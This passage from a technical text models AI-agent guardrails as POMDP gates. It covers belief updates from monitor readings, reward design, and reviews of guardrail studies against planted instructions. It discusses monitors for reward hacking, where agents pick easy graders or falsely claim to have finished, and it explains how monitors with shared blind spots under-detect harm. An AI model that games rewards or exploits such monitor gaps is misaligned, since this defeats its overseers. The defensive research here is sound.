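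The range in which mitigating is the best action depends heavily on the form mitigation takes. In *Risk-Based Access Control Decisions under Uncertainty*, Molloy, Dickens and colleagues (2011) consider a local gate that can allow a request, deny it, or defer to a central server that is always right. Allowing a valid request brings a gain g, allowing an invalid one causes damage d₁, denying a valid one causes damage d₂, and deferring carries a penalty c. Deferring becomes better than allowing when the probability that the request is invalid exceeds c/d₁, and denying becomes better than deferring when it exceeds 1 − c/(g + d₂). With the example's rewards for approving and refusing and a penalty of 4 per question, the gate would defer when that probability is between 0.04 and 0.67. An infallible reviewer would therefore take over much of the range in which the gate now refuses, while a tired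 reviewer would take over less of it.

Always obeying the strictest of several monitors can also be stricter than the lines justify. *MAS-Guard* does this when its guardrails disagree, which keeps the outcome predictable. But if it had three monitors as good as the invented one, with independent errors, 27% of benign proposals would get at least one flag. If only one of the three flags a first proposal, p falls from 0.02 to 0.008 because the other two rarely miss harm, so the one-step rule would approve the proposal.

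### Where the rewards come from

A company can estimate some rewards from its records, such as the staff time an automatic answer saves or the cost of a delayed one. The cost of harm is harder to estimate, because serious incidents are rare and the average cost depends on the worst of them.

In *Implementing Access Control Markov Decision Processes with GLPK/GMPL*, Morisset (2012) asks how anyone would know that a reward is −10 and not −42. His example has a physician, a nurse and a patient's record that the nurse doesn't normally have permission to read. Letting the nurse read it has a reward of −10, and leaving it unread in an emergency has a reward of −20. If the gate considers only the immediate reward, it allows the nurse access in an emergency and denies it otherwise. Changing −10 to −42 reverses the decision in an emergency, because −42 is worse than −20. When there is no emergency,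 the gate still denies access, because denying it carries no penalty.

The exact number matters only if a plausible error would move a threshold past a likely value of the gate's belief. At the first decision in the invented example, p is either 0.005 or 0.14, and any loss between about 45 and 900 for approving in a harmful session leads the gate to approve after a quiet reading and mitigate after a flag. Later beliefs take many more values, so some will lie close to a threshold. But a modeller can check which numbers affect the decisions before spending much effort estimating them.

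Another approach is to start with a decision and work out the rewards it implies. If managers would start to withhold attachments once one session in twenty was harmful, they value the harm avoided at 19 times the usefulness lost. If they would block an action only when harm was more likely than not, they treat a harmful approval as no worse than a needless refusal. A cut-off of 0.5 on a well-calibrated classifier implies the same valuation, which few managers would accept if asked directly.

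*SAFETY SENTRY* implicitly builds such a valuation into its decision rule as well as its training labels. The guard model assigns probabilities to execute, ask and refuse. It refuses if "refuse" is the most probable label, and otherwise compares only execute and ask, using a threshold that the deployer can adjust. Suppose the probabilities are 45% for execute, 15% for ask and 40% for refuse (these numbers are invented). Execute then has 75% of the probability left after excluding refuse, so with a threshold of 0.7 the action runs, despite an estimated 40% chance that the guard should have refused it. *SAFETY SENTRY* describes refusal as a fixed safety floor, and adjusting the threshold never overrides a refusal, but the floor does not depend on how much damage the action could do.

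Harm and lost usefulness sometimes have no common unit, as when a company must weigh a possible breach of a customer's privacy against a slower reply. Any threshold still implies an exchange rate between them. The company can choose that rate openly, or it can compute the best policy for each of a range of rates and compare how much harm and useful work each policy would produce. The second approach narrows the choice to a few policies, but someone still has to pick one.

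Molloy and colleagues keep damage separate from ordinary gains and losses because they expect it to be rare and large. They propose that the gate either weigh expected gains and damage equally, penalise uncertainty about damage more heavily, or reject any decision that exceeds a separate risk limit, however useful it is. They tested the heavier penalty on permissions for system administrators at a large corporation. A gate that learned from past answers made up to 75% fewer calls to the central server than one that only stored them, and its total utility was up to eight times as high when stored answers seldom applied. The separate risk limit changes the problem more fundamentally, since there may be no finite exchange rate between gains and damage that produces the same policy.

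### Middle actions in recent guardrails

Many guardrails offer a third action besides approving and refusing, but don't assign rewards to any of the three. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail that can pass, hold or block an agent's proposed action. It keeps a numerical summary of the session and predicts how the action would change it. From this prediction it computes one score for immediate danger and another for risk building up over several steps. A high danger score triggers a block, and a high combined score triggers a hold. The developers set both cut-offs using safe runs, to limit the share of those runs that would set off an alarm, and did not account for how bad a missed harm would be.

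Hold and block have the same effect in the published procedure, which stops the run at the first intervention of either kind. Safe replacement actions might reduce the disruption, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their guardrail doesn't generate them.

On the test set most like its training data, in which risk accumulates over many steps, the guardrail intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised a false alarm in 3.7% of safe ones. With the same cut-offs, false alarms rose to 29.4% on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks with planted instructions. Cut-offs that meet a limit on false alarms in one setting may therefore fail to meet it in another.

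Lin and colleagues also ran a live test with 48 unsafe and 52 benign cases. Adding the guardrail raised the share of unsafe cases handled safely from 19% to 73%, and lowered the share of benign tasks completed from 94% to 90%. This trade looks good partly because almost half the test cases were unsafe. If one case in a thousand were unsafe and the same rates applied, the guardrail would be worth using only if missing an unsafe case were more than about 71 times as bad as failing to complete a benign task. The estimate is rough because the drop in completed benign tasks comes from just two cases.

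Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the middle action its own effect in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*. Their guardrail, TRIAD, chooses among proceed, update and refuse. An update withholds the action and gives the agent written feedback, such as an explanation that part of its plan follows a planted instruction. The agent revises the plan and TRIAD checks it again, with at most three attempts. A refusal ends the task. In POMDP terms, an update blocks the action and allows a retry, and its feedback may change the agent's state.

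Such feedback must be good enough to change what the agent does. When Sun and colleagues tested existing guardrails on planted instructions, the guardrails detected an average of 59% of the attacks. Yet fewer than 38% of the detected attacks failed, and the agent completed its original task in less than 3% of cases. By contrast, TRIAD reduced the success rate of attacks planted in tool responses from 69% to 8% across four agents, and raised the share of original tasks completed from 42% to 73%. Repeated retries were rare, as 93% of updates led to a decision to proceed or refuse at the next check.

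Whether TRIAD's training improved the guardrail depends on the rewards. Sun and colleagues also ran the same procedure with the language model as it was before they trained it on their examples. The results below are averages over the four agents, and every case contains an attack.

| Where the attack was planted | Guard model | Attacks that succeeded | Original tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
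| In the user's request | Untrained | 5.6% | 26.3% |
| In the user's request | Trained | 13.0% | 64.5% |
| In a tool's response | Untrained | 5.4% | 26.5% |
| In a tool's response | Trained | 7.8% | 72.7% |

The trained model completes far more tasks but lets more attacks through. It is the better choice only if the penalty for a successful attack is less than about five times the reward for a completed task when attacks are in the user's request, or about 19 times when they are in a tool's response. In the invented example, the penalty for a harmful approval is ten times the reward for an ordinary email. At that ratio, the company would prefer the untrained model for attacks in the user's request and the trained model for attacks in a tool's response.

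TRIAD's training labels also suggest that the example's single harmful state is too coarse. The developers labelled a session "update" if someone had planted an instruction in a legitimate task, and "refuse" if the user's own request was harmful. Feedback may bring the agent back to its task in the first case, but in the second the task itself is harmful. The example's 0.5 probability of returning to benign is an average over both cases, and a more careful model would separate them. Even in the first case the recovery may not last, because, as Sun and colleagues point out, the planted text can't simply be removed from the agent's context.

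### Reversibility as part of the reward

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) base their guardrail, *POLAR*, on whether anyone could undo the proposed action. For each tool, a person writes down how to reverse its effects and what the reversal would lose. POLAR searches these entries for a sequence of steps that would undo the action, and gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step, between 0 and 1. The design allows POLAR to approve the action, veto it, or escalate by asking the user for consent. The version in the main tests only approved or vetoed, and it vetoed any record change that scored below 0.80.

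Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six agents on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task reward improved in eight of the 18 combinations of agent and company. On a scale from 0 to 1, four of the six agents gained 0.11 to 0.18 when working for the airline, while one agent's reward fell from 0.46 to 0.21 when working for the shop. The shop's customers often wanted to return or exchange goods, and POLAR vetoed these requests because their effects reached outside the system. Kang and colleagues withheld the comparison with escalation because their stored results conflicted.

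Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with one airline agent, a version of the guardrail that treated almost every change as irreversible, and so vetoed nearly all of them, gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Task reward also doesn't measure how much harm the guardrail prevented, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge.

Reversibility still matters to the gate, but as part of the reward for a harmful approval. Suppose the company could undo an action, so that approving it in a harmful session carried a penalty of 20 instead of 100. The one-step rule would then approve up to p = 0.375 and never mitigate. For an irreversible action, it would still approve at p = 0.005, because the expected harm is small compared with the value of the work. POLAR measures how bad a mistake would be but does not estimate how likely one is, so it can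 veto an ordinary return.

### Gates that plan over several decisions

DreamGuard, TRIAD and POLAR all take the session's past into account, but none of them compares the sequences of decisions that could follow each of its own actions. DreamGuard predicts what happens if the proposed action goes ahead, but not what would follow a hold. TRIAD's retries follow a fixed procedure, and POLAR searches for a way back from the proposed action. Molloy and colleagues' payoffs concern one request at a time.

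Morisset's gate plans ahead. Its state records whether there is an emergency, which accesses the gate has already allowed, and the current request. Its only actions are allow and deny, and a linear program finds the policy with the highest total discounted reward. The gate observes the whole state, so this is an MDP, not a POMDP, although Morisset developed the approach from earlier work with Martinelli on partially observable models. Pandya and colleagues' POMDP also covers a sequence of decisions, but it has recovery actions instead of refusals.

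With a discount factor of 0.9, Morisset varied the probability that a calm day turns into an emergency to find the threshold above which it was worth letting the nurse read the record in advance. The threshold was 0.5 if no further request could follow, about 0.19 if the gate could allow each access only once, and between 0.09 and 0.10 if requests continued forever. The rewards were the same in all three cases.

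The decision on a single request also depended on the model's assumptions about what followed. Morisset first assigned zero value to everything after the request. With a 10% chance of an emergency, denying the nurse was then worth −2 and allowing access −10, so the gate denied it. When he let the penalty for an unread record continue through the emergency, the value of denying fell to −105.26 while allowing stayed at −10, which reversed the decision.

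## Keeping the belief up to date from monitor readings

The gate updates its belief by first predicting how its last action is likely to have changed the hidden state, then correcting that prediction using the monitor's latest reading.

### Predict and correct

Write b(s) for the old belief in state s, a for the action and o for the reading. The predicted belief m(s′) adds up all the ways of arriving in state s′:

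m(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The corrected belief b′(s′) weighs each prediction by the probability of the reading in that state:

b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) m(s′) / Σₓ Z(x, a, o) m(x)

The denominator is the overall probability of the reading, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs sum to one.

Both formulas follow from Bayes' rule. If h is the history behind the old belief, the rule gives

P(s′ | h, a, o) = P(o | s′, h, a) P(s′ | h, a) / P(o | h, a)

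In a POMDP the reading depends only on the new state and the last action, so the first factor is Z(s′, a, o). By the Markov property, the second factor is the average of T(s, a, s′) over the possible old states s, weighted by b(s). The weights don't change when the gate acts, because the gate chose its action from h alone and the choice reveals nothing more about the session. If a person with information of their own could overrule the gate, this would no longer hold, and the modeller would have to treat the overruling as an observation.

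In the invented example, let k be the probability that a harmful session is followed by a harmful state: 1 after an approval, 0.5 after a mitigation and 0.02 after a refusal. A benign session is followed by a harmful state with probability 0.02 in all three cases. The whole update is then:

Predict: m = kp + 0.02(1 − p)

Correct after a flag: p′ = 0.8m / (0.1 + 0.7m)

Correct after a quiet reading: p′ = 0.2m / (0.9 − 0.7m)

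These formulas also turn the earlier informal argument that the belief is a sufficient statistic into a proof. For any history h with belief b and any action a, the expected immediate reward is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), the probability of each reading is the denominator above, and the next belief after that reading is b′. All three depend on h only through b, so they are the same for any two histories with the same belief. Repeating the argument for each later step shows that any plan of action has the same expected total reward after either history, so the same plans are best after both.

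### The example, step by step

Suppose the gate's belief is 0.02 partway through a session. (It would be 0.021 if the monitor flagged the first email, the gate mitigated it, and the monitor did not flag the second.) A gate that follows the one-step rule approves at this belief, then goes through the steps below.

| Event | p | One-step rule |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.02 | Approve |
| Prediction after the approval | 0.0396 | |
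| The next reading is quiet | 0.009 | Approve |
| The next reading is a flag | 0.248 | Mitigate |
| Prediction after the mitigation | 0.139 | |
| The second reading is quiet | 0.035 | Approve |
| The second reading is a flag | 0.564 | Refuse |

The prediction almost doubles p before the monitor produces a reading, because a benign session has had another chance to turn harmful. The mitigation lowers p from 0.248 to 0.139. If the gate had approved at 0.248 instead, the same second flag would have raised p to 0.74.

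On average, the readings themselves don't change p. After the approval, the predicted probability of a flag is 12.8%. The updated p is 0.248 if there is a flag and 0.009 if there isn't, and weighting these values by their probabilities gives 0.0396, the value of p before the reading. This is a useful check on a program that implements the update.

The prediction step is easy to leave out. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) describes a program that keeps a belief on behalf of a language-model agent, and reports that the algorithm in an earlier version of the paper omitted this step by accident. Without it, the belief is correct only if the state never changes. At the gate, the omission would make p far too low after a long run of quiet readings. Ten quiet readings from the start of a session would lower p to about 6 in a billion, and the monitor would then have to flag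 eight proposals in a row before the one-step rule stopped approving. With the prediction included, p never falls below about 0.005, and a single flag after ten quiet readings raises it to 0.17.

### Likelihood ratios and monitor scores

The correction is simpler in terms of odds, which are the probability of harmful divided by the probability of benign:

new odds = likelihood ratio × predicted odds

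The likelihood ratio is the probability of the reading in a harmful session divided by its probability in a benign one. It is 0.8/0.1 = 8 for a flag and 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 for a quiet reading, so a flag multiplies the odds by 8 and a quiet reading divides them by 4.5. Predicted odds of 0.041 become 0.33 after a flag, which corresponds to the probability of 0.248 in the table.

This form separates the evidence from the base rate, which is how common harm was to begin with. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) applies this separation to a recognition system, in which the recogniser outputs only the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and the user adds the logarithm of the prior odds.

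Most monitors output a score instead, which is not a likelihood ratio and may have no fixed scale. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a paper on threat scores in cybersecurity, gives the example of two classifiers that score the same event 3.5 and 17.4. Neither number means much alone, and there is no direct way to combine them. According to *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016), only the rank order of such scores has meaning until they are converted to likelihood ratios.

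A score that is a well-calibrated probability has a different problem because it already includes a base rate. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that a classifier's probabilities reflect how common each class was in its training data, or the weights its developers gave the classes. If the classes occur at different rates in use, the probabilities are wrong.

Dividing the odds in the monitor's output by the odds of harm in its training data gives the likelihood ratio. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) does this for evidence about what a phone's owner was doing. It fits a curve that turns raw scores into probabilities, converts these to odds, and divides by the ratio of the two kinds of sample in the training set. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) uses the same correction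 to adapt a classifier to a different class balance.

Suppose a monitor reports a 60% probability of harm when the gate's predicted belief is 0.0396. The correct new belief depends heavily on the monitor's training set.

| Harmful share of the training set | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.375 | 0.015 |

In the last row, a report of 60% is evidence that the session is benign, because the monitor would have reported 80% with no information about the session. The correction assumes that harmful sessions in the training set resemble the ones that will reach the gate.

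Hammar and Stadler measured how often each number of alerts and login attempts occurred with and without an intrusion, over 21,000 half-minute steps in a copy of a company network. They used these frequencies directly as the likelihoods, so they didn't need the conversion.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the readings are independent given the hidden state. Suppose the company adds a second monitor, and both flag a proposal when the predicted belief is 0.0396. If their errors are independent, the two flags multiply the odds by 64 and p rises to 0.725. If the second monitor copies the first, its flag adds no information and p rises only to 0.248. Under the one-step rule, the action is to refuse in the first case and to mitigate in the second.

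In general, the second reading's likelihood ratio must be conditional on the first reading. Suppose the second monitor copies the first half of the time and otherwise makes an independent judgement. When the first monitor flags a session, the second also flags it 90% of the time if the session is harmful and 55% of the time if it is benign. The second flag's likelihood ratio is then 1.6 instead of 8, and p is 0.35. Two monitors built on the same language model could easily be this similar.

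The same applies to quiet readings from monitors that share a blind spot. Suppose three monitors read a proposal, and none of them can recognise 10% of harmful proposals, which they flag no more often than benign ones. Three quiet readings then divide the odds of harm by 9, but a gate that assumed the monitors were independent would divide them by 91. However many monitors share the blind spot, their quiet readings together can't divide the odds by more than 10.

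The accurate remedy is to include the shared cause in the hidden state, for example by splitting "harmful" into a recognisable and an unrecognisable kind. The readings are then independent given the state, so the ordinary update works. This requires knowing what the monitors have in common.

A cruder remedy is to scale down the strength of the evidence. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (1994) combines the evidence from a document's words as if they were independent, then multiplies the log of the resulting likelihood ratio by a fitted coefficient, partly to dampen the extreme values that this assumption produces. A coefficient of one half would reduce the two flags' combined ratio from 64 to 8, which is right if one monitor copies the other. But it would also reduce a single flag's ratio from 8 to 2.8, even though no evidence had been counted twice.

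### A language model as the sensor

If the monitor is a language model that reads emails, nobody can write down the probability of a particular email in a benign or a harmful session. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, replaces the missing likelihood with the model's own judgement. The language model reads the evidence and returns a probability q(s) for each hidden state, and the filter computes

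b′(s) = q(s)^η m(s) / C

where C makes the beliefs sum to one. The exponent η, between 0 and 1, sets how much the filter trusts the language model. At 0 the filter ignores it, and at 1 it uses the output in full. Dixon calls this a tempered update. If the model gives the session an 89% chance of being harmful and the predicted belief is 0.0396, the new belief is 0.25 with η = 1 and 0.10 with η = 0.5.

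Dixon also shows that b′ is the one belief b that minimises

KL(b‖m) − η Σₛ b(s) log q(s)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far b departs from the prediction. The second is lower when b favours states to which the language model assigns high probability, and η sets the relative weight of the two terms. Dixon's proof uses a Lagrange multiplier, but a shorter proof substitutes the formula for b′, which turns the expression into KL(b‖b′) − log C. Since C doesn't depend on b, and the divergence is zero only when b equals b′, the minimum is at b′. This shows that the update is a consistent compromise between prediction and evidence, but not that the resulting probabilities are correct.

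They can be badly wrong, because q(s) is the model's probability of the state given the evidence, whereas Bayes' rule needs the probability of the evidence given the state. The two are proportional only if the language model's prior gives every state equal probability. Suppose instead that its prior reflects the base rate, with about 4% of sessions harmful at this point, and that it correctly outputs 0.248 after the flag. The filter then applies the base rate a second time, and the gate's probability of harm, p, falls from 0.0396 to 0.013 even though the flag is evidence of harm. Tempering doesn't solve this, because with two states any output below one half lowers p for any positive η.

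The solution is to divide q(s) by the language model's own prior before using it, as with any other classifier. That prior is hard to determine because nobody can count the classes in a general-purpose model's training data. *BASIL* (2025), a method for assessing sycophancy in language models, uses the model's stated prior and rescales its later probabilities when a better prior is available. A gate could also get a stated prior by asking the model for its estimate before showing it the email, but the answer may vary with the wording of the question.

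The filter can also count earlier evidence more than once. If the language model reads the whole session log at every step, a suspicious line in the first email will influence its answer at every later step, and the filter will treat each answer as new evidence. The model should either see only what is new or produce the belief without a filter. Dixon's earlier paper on validating agents takes the second approach and treats the language model's output as an approximate belief.

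Dixon tested the tempered filter on daily US share prices from 2021 to 2025. The hidden state was one of four market regimes: risk-on (investors are confident), neutral, risk-off (they are defensive) and crisis. The filtered belief determined the position in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, from a full investment in a risk-on market to an equally large bet against the index in a crisis.

Neutral was the most probable regime on 84% of days, risk-off and crisis on about 8% each, and risk-on on none. The probabilities of risk-off and crisis rose during the tariff turmoil of March and April 2025, and the probability of crisis rose again during the fighting between Israel and Iran that June. The portfolio returned 4.4% a year with a volatility of 10.7%, and its largest fall from a peak was 9%.

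These results are plausible but give little evidence about whether the filter works. Dixon doesn't report the value of η, the transition probabilities or the results without the filter. He defines a score for the accuracy of the beliefs but gives no value for it. The language model's training data may also have covered these events. Neutral could dominate because it describes the period fairly, but it would also dominate if the filter counted the model's bias toward "neutral" as new evidence every day.

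Dixon uses the belief to compute a risk measure called Belief-at-Risk. It multiplies the uncertainty of the belief by the average loss on the worst 5% of the last 60 trading days, and increases the result if the belief has just changed sharply. The measure is therefore close to zero whenever the belief is nearly certain, even if it is wrong. Dixon warns that a confident but mistaken agent can be very risky, so a gate shouldn't rely on this measure to detect one.

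### Signals that depend on context

The update also assumes that a reading is equally strong evidence wherever it occurs. Wilhelm and Kao (2026) tested this assumption in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, for a monitor that reads a language model's internal activations. The monitor looks for reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure of success without doing the intended task.

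Wilhelm and Kao fine-tuned several versions of a Qwen language model on harmless examples, examples of reward hacking, or a mixture of the two. They trained the monitor to score activations from 0 to 1, distinguishing the version trained only on harmless examples from the one trained only on reward hacking. Then they ran all the versions as agents in a text-based game with added opportunities to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished.

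| Share of reward-hacking examples | Average monitor score | Actions that exploited a loophole |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.28 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.89 | 45.0% |
| All | 0.97 | 1.9% |

The version with the highest score cheated far less often than the one trained on an even mixture. A Llama model trained only on reward hacking scored 0.75 on average but never used a loophole. A high score may therefore correctly indicate a lasting tendency to cheat without showing that the next action will be a cheat. A gate that treats this tendency and the risk of a single action as the same thing will use the score incorrectly.

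Wilhelm and Kao then tried to predict, at each step, whether the agent's next action would be bad, broadly defined to include invalid and counterproductive moves. They scored the predictions by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged steps that precede a bad action, averaged over all cut-offs. Random guessing would score 0.53, because 53% of the 7,322 steps were followed by a bad action. The monitor's score alone reached 0.55, and a measure of the model's uncertainty about its next word reached 0.63. Combining both with context, such as the previous action and the number of steps taken, gave 0.69. Some of this gain may come from the context alone, since an agent that has just made a bad move may well make another.

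Context was less useful for predicting loophole actions, which followed only 184 of the steps. The monitor's score alone raised average precision from 0.025 to 0.134, and adding everything else raised it only to 0.137. Inspecting the riskiest fifth of steps would catch 68% of these actions if the steps were ranked by the score alone, and 60% if they were ranked by the full combination. The evidence for using context is therefore strong for bad actions in general but weak for deliberate cheating. The table, which compares differently trained models in the same game, shows that a monitor's readings may need to be reinterpreted whenever the company updates its agent.

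A POMDP can accommodate both findings by letting Z depend on the agent's version and on the context available to the gate. Suppose the invented monitor flags 40% of benign emails about fraud complaints, because they mention stolen passwords and bank details, but still flags 80% of proposals in harmful sessions. A flag on such an email then has a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 8, and raises p from 0.0396 to only 0.08. The update formula stays the same, but someone has to estimate the monitor's error rates separately for each context.

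### Particle filters and learned memory

With two hidden states, the exact update takes a few multiplications. The number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of states, and *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025) points out that the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components in a system. The water plant's 7,500 states require up to 56 million multiplications per update. A computer can easily do one such update, but each of Le and Stadler's training runs had five million steps.

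A particle filter replaces the exact belief with a sample of possible states, called particles. Suppose the gate keeps 1,000 particles, of which 20 are harmful and 980 benign. After an approval, the filter draws a next state for each particle from the transition probabilities, which leaves about 40 harmful ones. If the monitor then raises a flag, each harmful particle gets a weight of 0.8 and each benign one a weight of 0.1. The filter draws 1,000 new particles in proportion to these weights, and about 248 of them are harmful, in line with the exact answer. The estimate converges to the exact belief as the number of particles grows.

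With too few particles, rare states can vanish from the sample. Suppose the gate has only 100 particles, its belief is 0.009, and it approves. There is a 5% chance that none of the particles will be harmful when the next reading arrives. A flag then has no harmful particles to give more weight to, so p stays at zero. This matters particularly for a gate, because the rarest states may also be the most damaging.

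Le and Stadler used 500 particles for the water plant and trained a defender on the resulting belief. They compared it with defenders that saw only the latest reading or the latest four readings. Against all three types of attacker, the defender with the belief had lower costs than the other two, and its costs were close to those of a defender that could see the true state. The defender with four readings tended to do slightly worse than the one with a single reading, so adding a few past readings did not provide the benefit of a belief.

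Even this defender didn't receive the whole belief, only a separate set of probabilities for each computer, each tank and the attacker's last action. These separate probabilities omit the correlations between components. If each of two computers has a 50% chance of being compromised, the probabilities are the same whether exactly one of them must be compromised or either both or neither must be.

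For the much larger CAGE-2 problem, Le and Stadler gave the defender a single state drawn at random from the particles. This makes the input small enough for a neural network, but it discards the uncertainty. If the invented gate did the same at p = 0.248 and took the drawn state to be true, it would approve three times in four, refuse otherwise and never mitigate. Its expected immediate reward would be −13.4, compared with −0.4 for mitigating. Training can make a policy rely less on the sample, but the policy's input still doesn't include how uncertain the belief is.

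*Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Gupta, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) studied such summaries in eight tasks, with the same particle filter and learning algorithm in each. In one task, a simulated robot had to find a target in one of two pairs of hiding places while avoiding the other pair. Both arrangements had the same mean and covariance, so a policy given only those figures could not tell which pair was safe.

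In another task, the policy had to guess a hidden whole number from readings that were all odd if the number was odd and all even if it was even. When the researchers trained the summary and the policy together from rewards alone, no summary led to correct guesses more than 57% of the time. Training three of the summarising networks beforehand to predict the probability of each number raised this to 87%. Training them to reconstruct the particles was much less reliable, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that a faithful summary of the belief isn't necessarily useful for choosing actions.

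The alternative is to drop the explicit belief and let a neural network learn what to remember, as DeepContext does with conversations. Learned memory doesn't need transition or observation probabilities, which is a great advantage when nobody knows them. But Gupta and colleagues point out that with an explicit belief, engineers can replace a sensor or improve the filter without retraining the policy, and investigators can check after a failure whether the belief was wrong or the policy acted badly on a correct one. The experiments don't show which approach performs better, because their only alternative to a belief was a window of recent raw observations. The window nearly matched the best summaries in the hiding-place task and generally did worse in the harder tasks. In three of the harder tasks, however, the belief-based policies had complete information from the first step, while the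 window started empty.

A language model that reads the session log also has a kind of learned memory. Chattopadhayay and Halder object that it may respond differently to two logs that imply the same belief because their wording or order differs. Their program therefore gives the language model only the current belief, not the log. They report better task results, better-calibrated beliefs and more consistent decisions in two test problems, one of them a simulated cyberattack. In both, the program had the transition and observation probabilities it needed. A company's gate would have only estimates. If those estimates leave something out, such as a blind spot in the monitor, the log might still contain evidence of it, but the language model would not have access to the log.

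## Computing a policy by looking ahead

A gate that plans ahead also counts the value of the beliefs an action may lead to, which the one-step rule ignores. The belief update gives the beliefs that can follow an action and the probability of each.

### The Bellman equation over beliefs

The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines the value function V, the best expected total reward obtainable from each belief:

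V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

The first sum is the expected immediate reward of action a. In the second sum, P(o | b, a) is the probability of getting reading o after the action, which is the denominator in the belief update, and b′ is the updated belief after that reading. The second sum is the average value of the next belief, and the discount factor γ reduces this value because it comes one step later. The best action at b is the one that maximizes the whole bracket.

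V appears on both sides, so the equation doesn't give its values directly. Value iteration finds them by working backwards. With no decisions left, every belief has value 0. Putting those zeros into the right-hand side gives V₁, the value with one decision left. Its policy is the one-step rule. Putting V₁ into the right-hand side gives V₂, and so on.

Because γ is below 1, the values converge as the number of steps grows. Kaelbling and colleagues' rule is to stop once a further round changes no value by more than ε. The resulting policy then falls short of the best one by at most 2εγ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.95, this bound is 38ε, so stopping when the largest change is 0.01 guarantees a policy within 0.38 of the best.

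### Two steps of the invented example

Suppose the gate has two decisions left and p is 0.04. The one-step rule approves. Looking one step further favours mitigation by a hair.

| | Approve | Mitigate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected immediate reward | 5.60 | 4.96 |
| Predicted p at the next proposal | 0.0592 | 0.0392 |
| If the monitor then raises a flag | p = 0.335, refuse | p = 0.246, mitigate |
| If the reading is quiet | p = 0.014, approve | p = 0.009, approve |
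| Expected reward of the second decision | 7.10 | 7.81 |
| Total, with the second reward discounted | 12.34 | **12.38** |

Mitigating earns 0.64 less now but makes the session less likely to be harmful, which raises the discounted value of the second decision by 0.68. Refusing has a total of 6.33, far below the other two actions.

Repeating the calculation for every p gives lower thresholds. The gate now starts to mitigate at 0.040 instead of 0.048, and to refuse at 0.184 instead of 0.286. Ignoring the first change does little harm, because the two actions are almost equally good between the old and new thresholds. The second change matters more. At p = 0.248, the belief after one flag in the earlier worked example, following the one-step rule and mitigating yields an expected 4.11 over two steps, whereas refusing yields 6.75.

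Refusing is the best action there only because it restarts the session. The restart lowers the next predicted belief to 0.02, so the second decision is usually an ordinary approval. If a refusal instead blocked the email but left the session running in its current state, refusing at 0.248 would be worth 1.14, and mitigation, still worth 4.11, would be better. The threshold for refusing would rise to 0.339, above the one-step threshold. Planning ahead favours whichever action improves the next state, so it doesn't always make a gate stricter. If refusal doesn't restart the session, only mitigation improves the next state.

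With an unlimited horizon and refusals that restart the session, the thresholds settle at about 0.04 and 0.18, so the second step accounts for nearly all of the change. Planning adds little reward in this example because the monitor is accurate and a restart loses little reward. At the start of a session, before the first reading, the best policy is worth about 163 in total reward, while a gate with no memory, which approves after every quiet reading and refuses after every flag, is worth about 162.

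If a refusal leaves the session running, the value of the same crude gate drops from 162 to about 9, because hijacked sessions continue indefinitely and a fifth of their proposals get past the monitor. Mitigating on every flag would be worth about 151. Modelling the consequences of refusal incorrectly can therefore lose far more value than planning too few steps ahead.

### What a reading is worth

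The second sum in the Bellman equation already includes the benefit of a reading, because the gate can choose a different action after each possible reading. The equation therefore has no separate term for information.

To isolate that benefit, suppose only one decision remains and the belief is 0.0592, the prediction after an approval at 0.04. Without a reading, the gate's best choice is to mitigate, for an expected reward of 4.46. With a reading, it approves when the monitor is quiet, which happens 86% of the time, and refuses otherwise, for an expected reward of 7.10. The difference, 2.63, is the most the company should pay for the reading. A perfect monitor would raise the expected reward to 9.41.

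A reading has no value if it can't change the decision. If the predicted belief before the last decision were above 0.64, the gate would refuse even after a quiet reading, so switching the monitor off wouldn't change the decision.

Readings in the invented gate example carry no penalty, but Kaelbling and colleagues use a small problem in which gathering information reduces the reward. A person faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the door with the prize gives a reward of 10, opening the door with the tiger gives −100, and listening gives −1. Listening indicates the correct door 85% of the time. After the person opens either door, the problem restarts with the tiger placed at random.

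With one decision left, the best policy opens a door if that door is at least 90% likely to be the right one. With two decisions left, it never opens a door first, however certain the tiger's position seems. Opening a door discards everything learned so far, so the last decision would have to be made without any information about where the tiger is. The restart makes refusal attractive at the gate, but it is a drawback here because the old belief was worth keeping.

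Over an unlimited horizon, the best policy for the tiger problem is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times behind one door than behind the other, then open the door with fewer sounds. An agent can follow this policy with only a counter, without updating a belief. If listening is only 65% accurate, the lead has to be five. Kaelbling and colleagues extract controllers like this one automatically from the computed value function, but they know of no advance limit on a controller's size.

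### Why the value function is made of straight lines

A belief can take infinitely many values, so computing V separately for each is impossible. But when the number of remaining steps is finite, V has a simple shape that makes the calculation possible.

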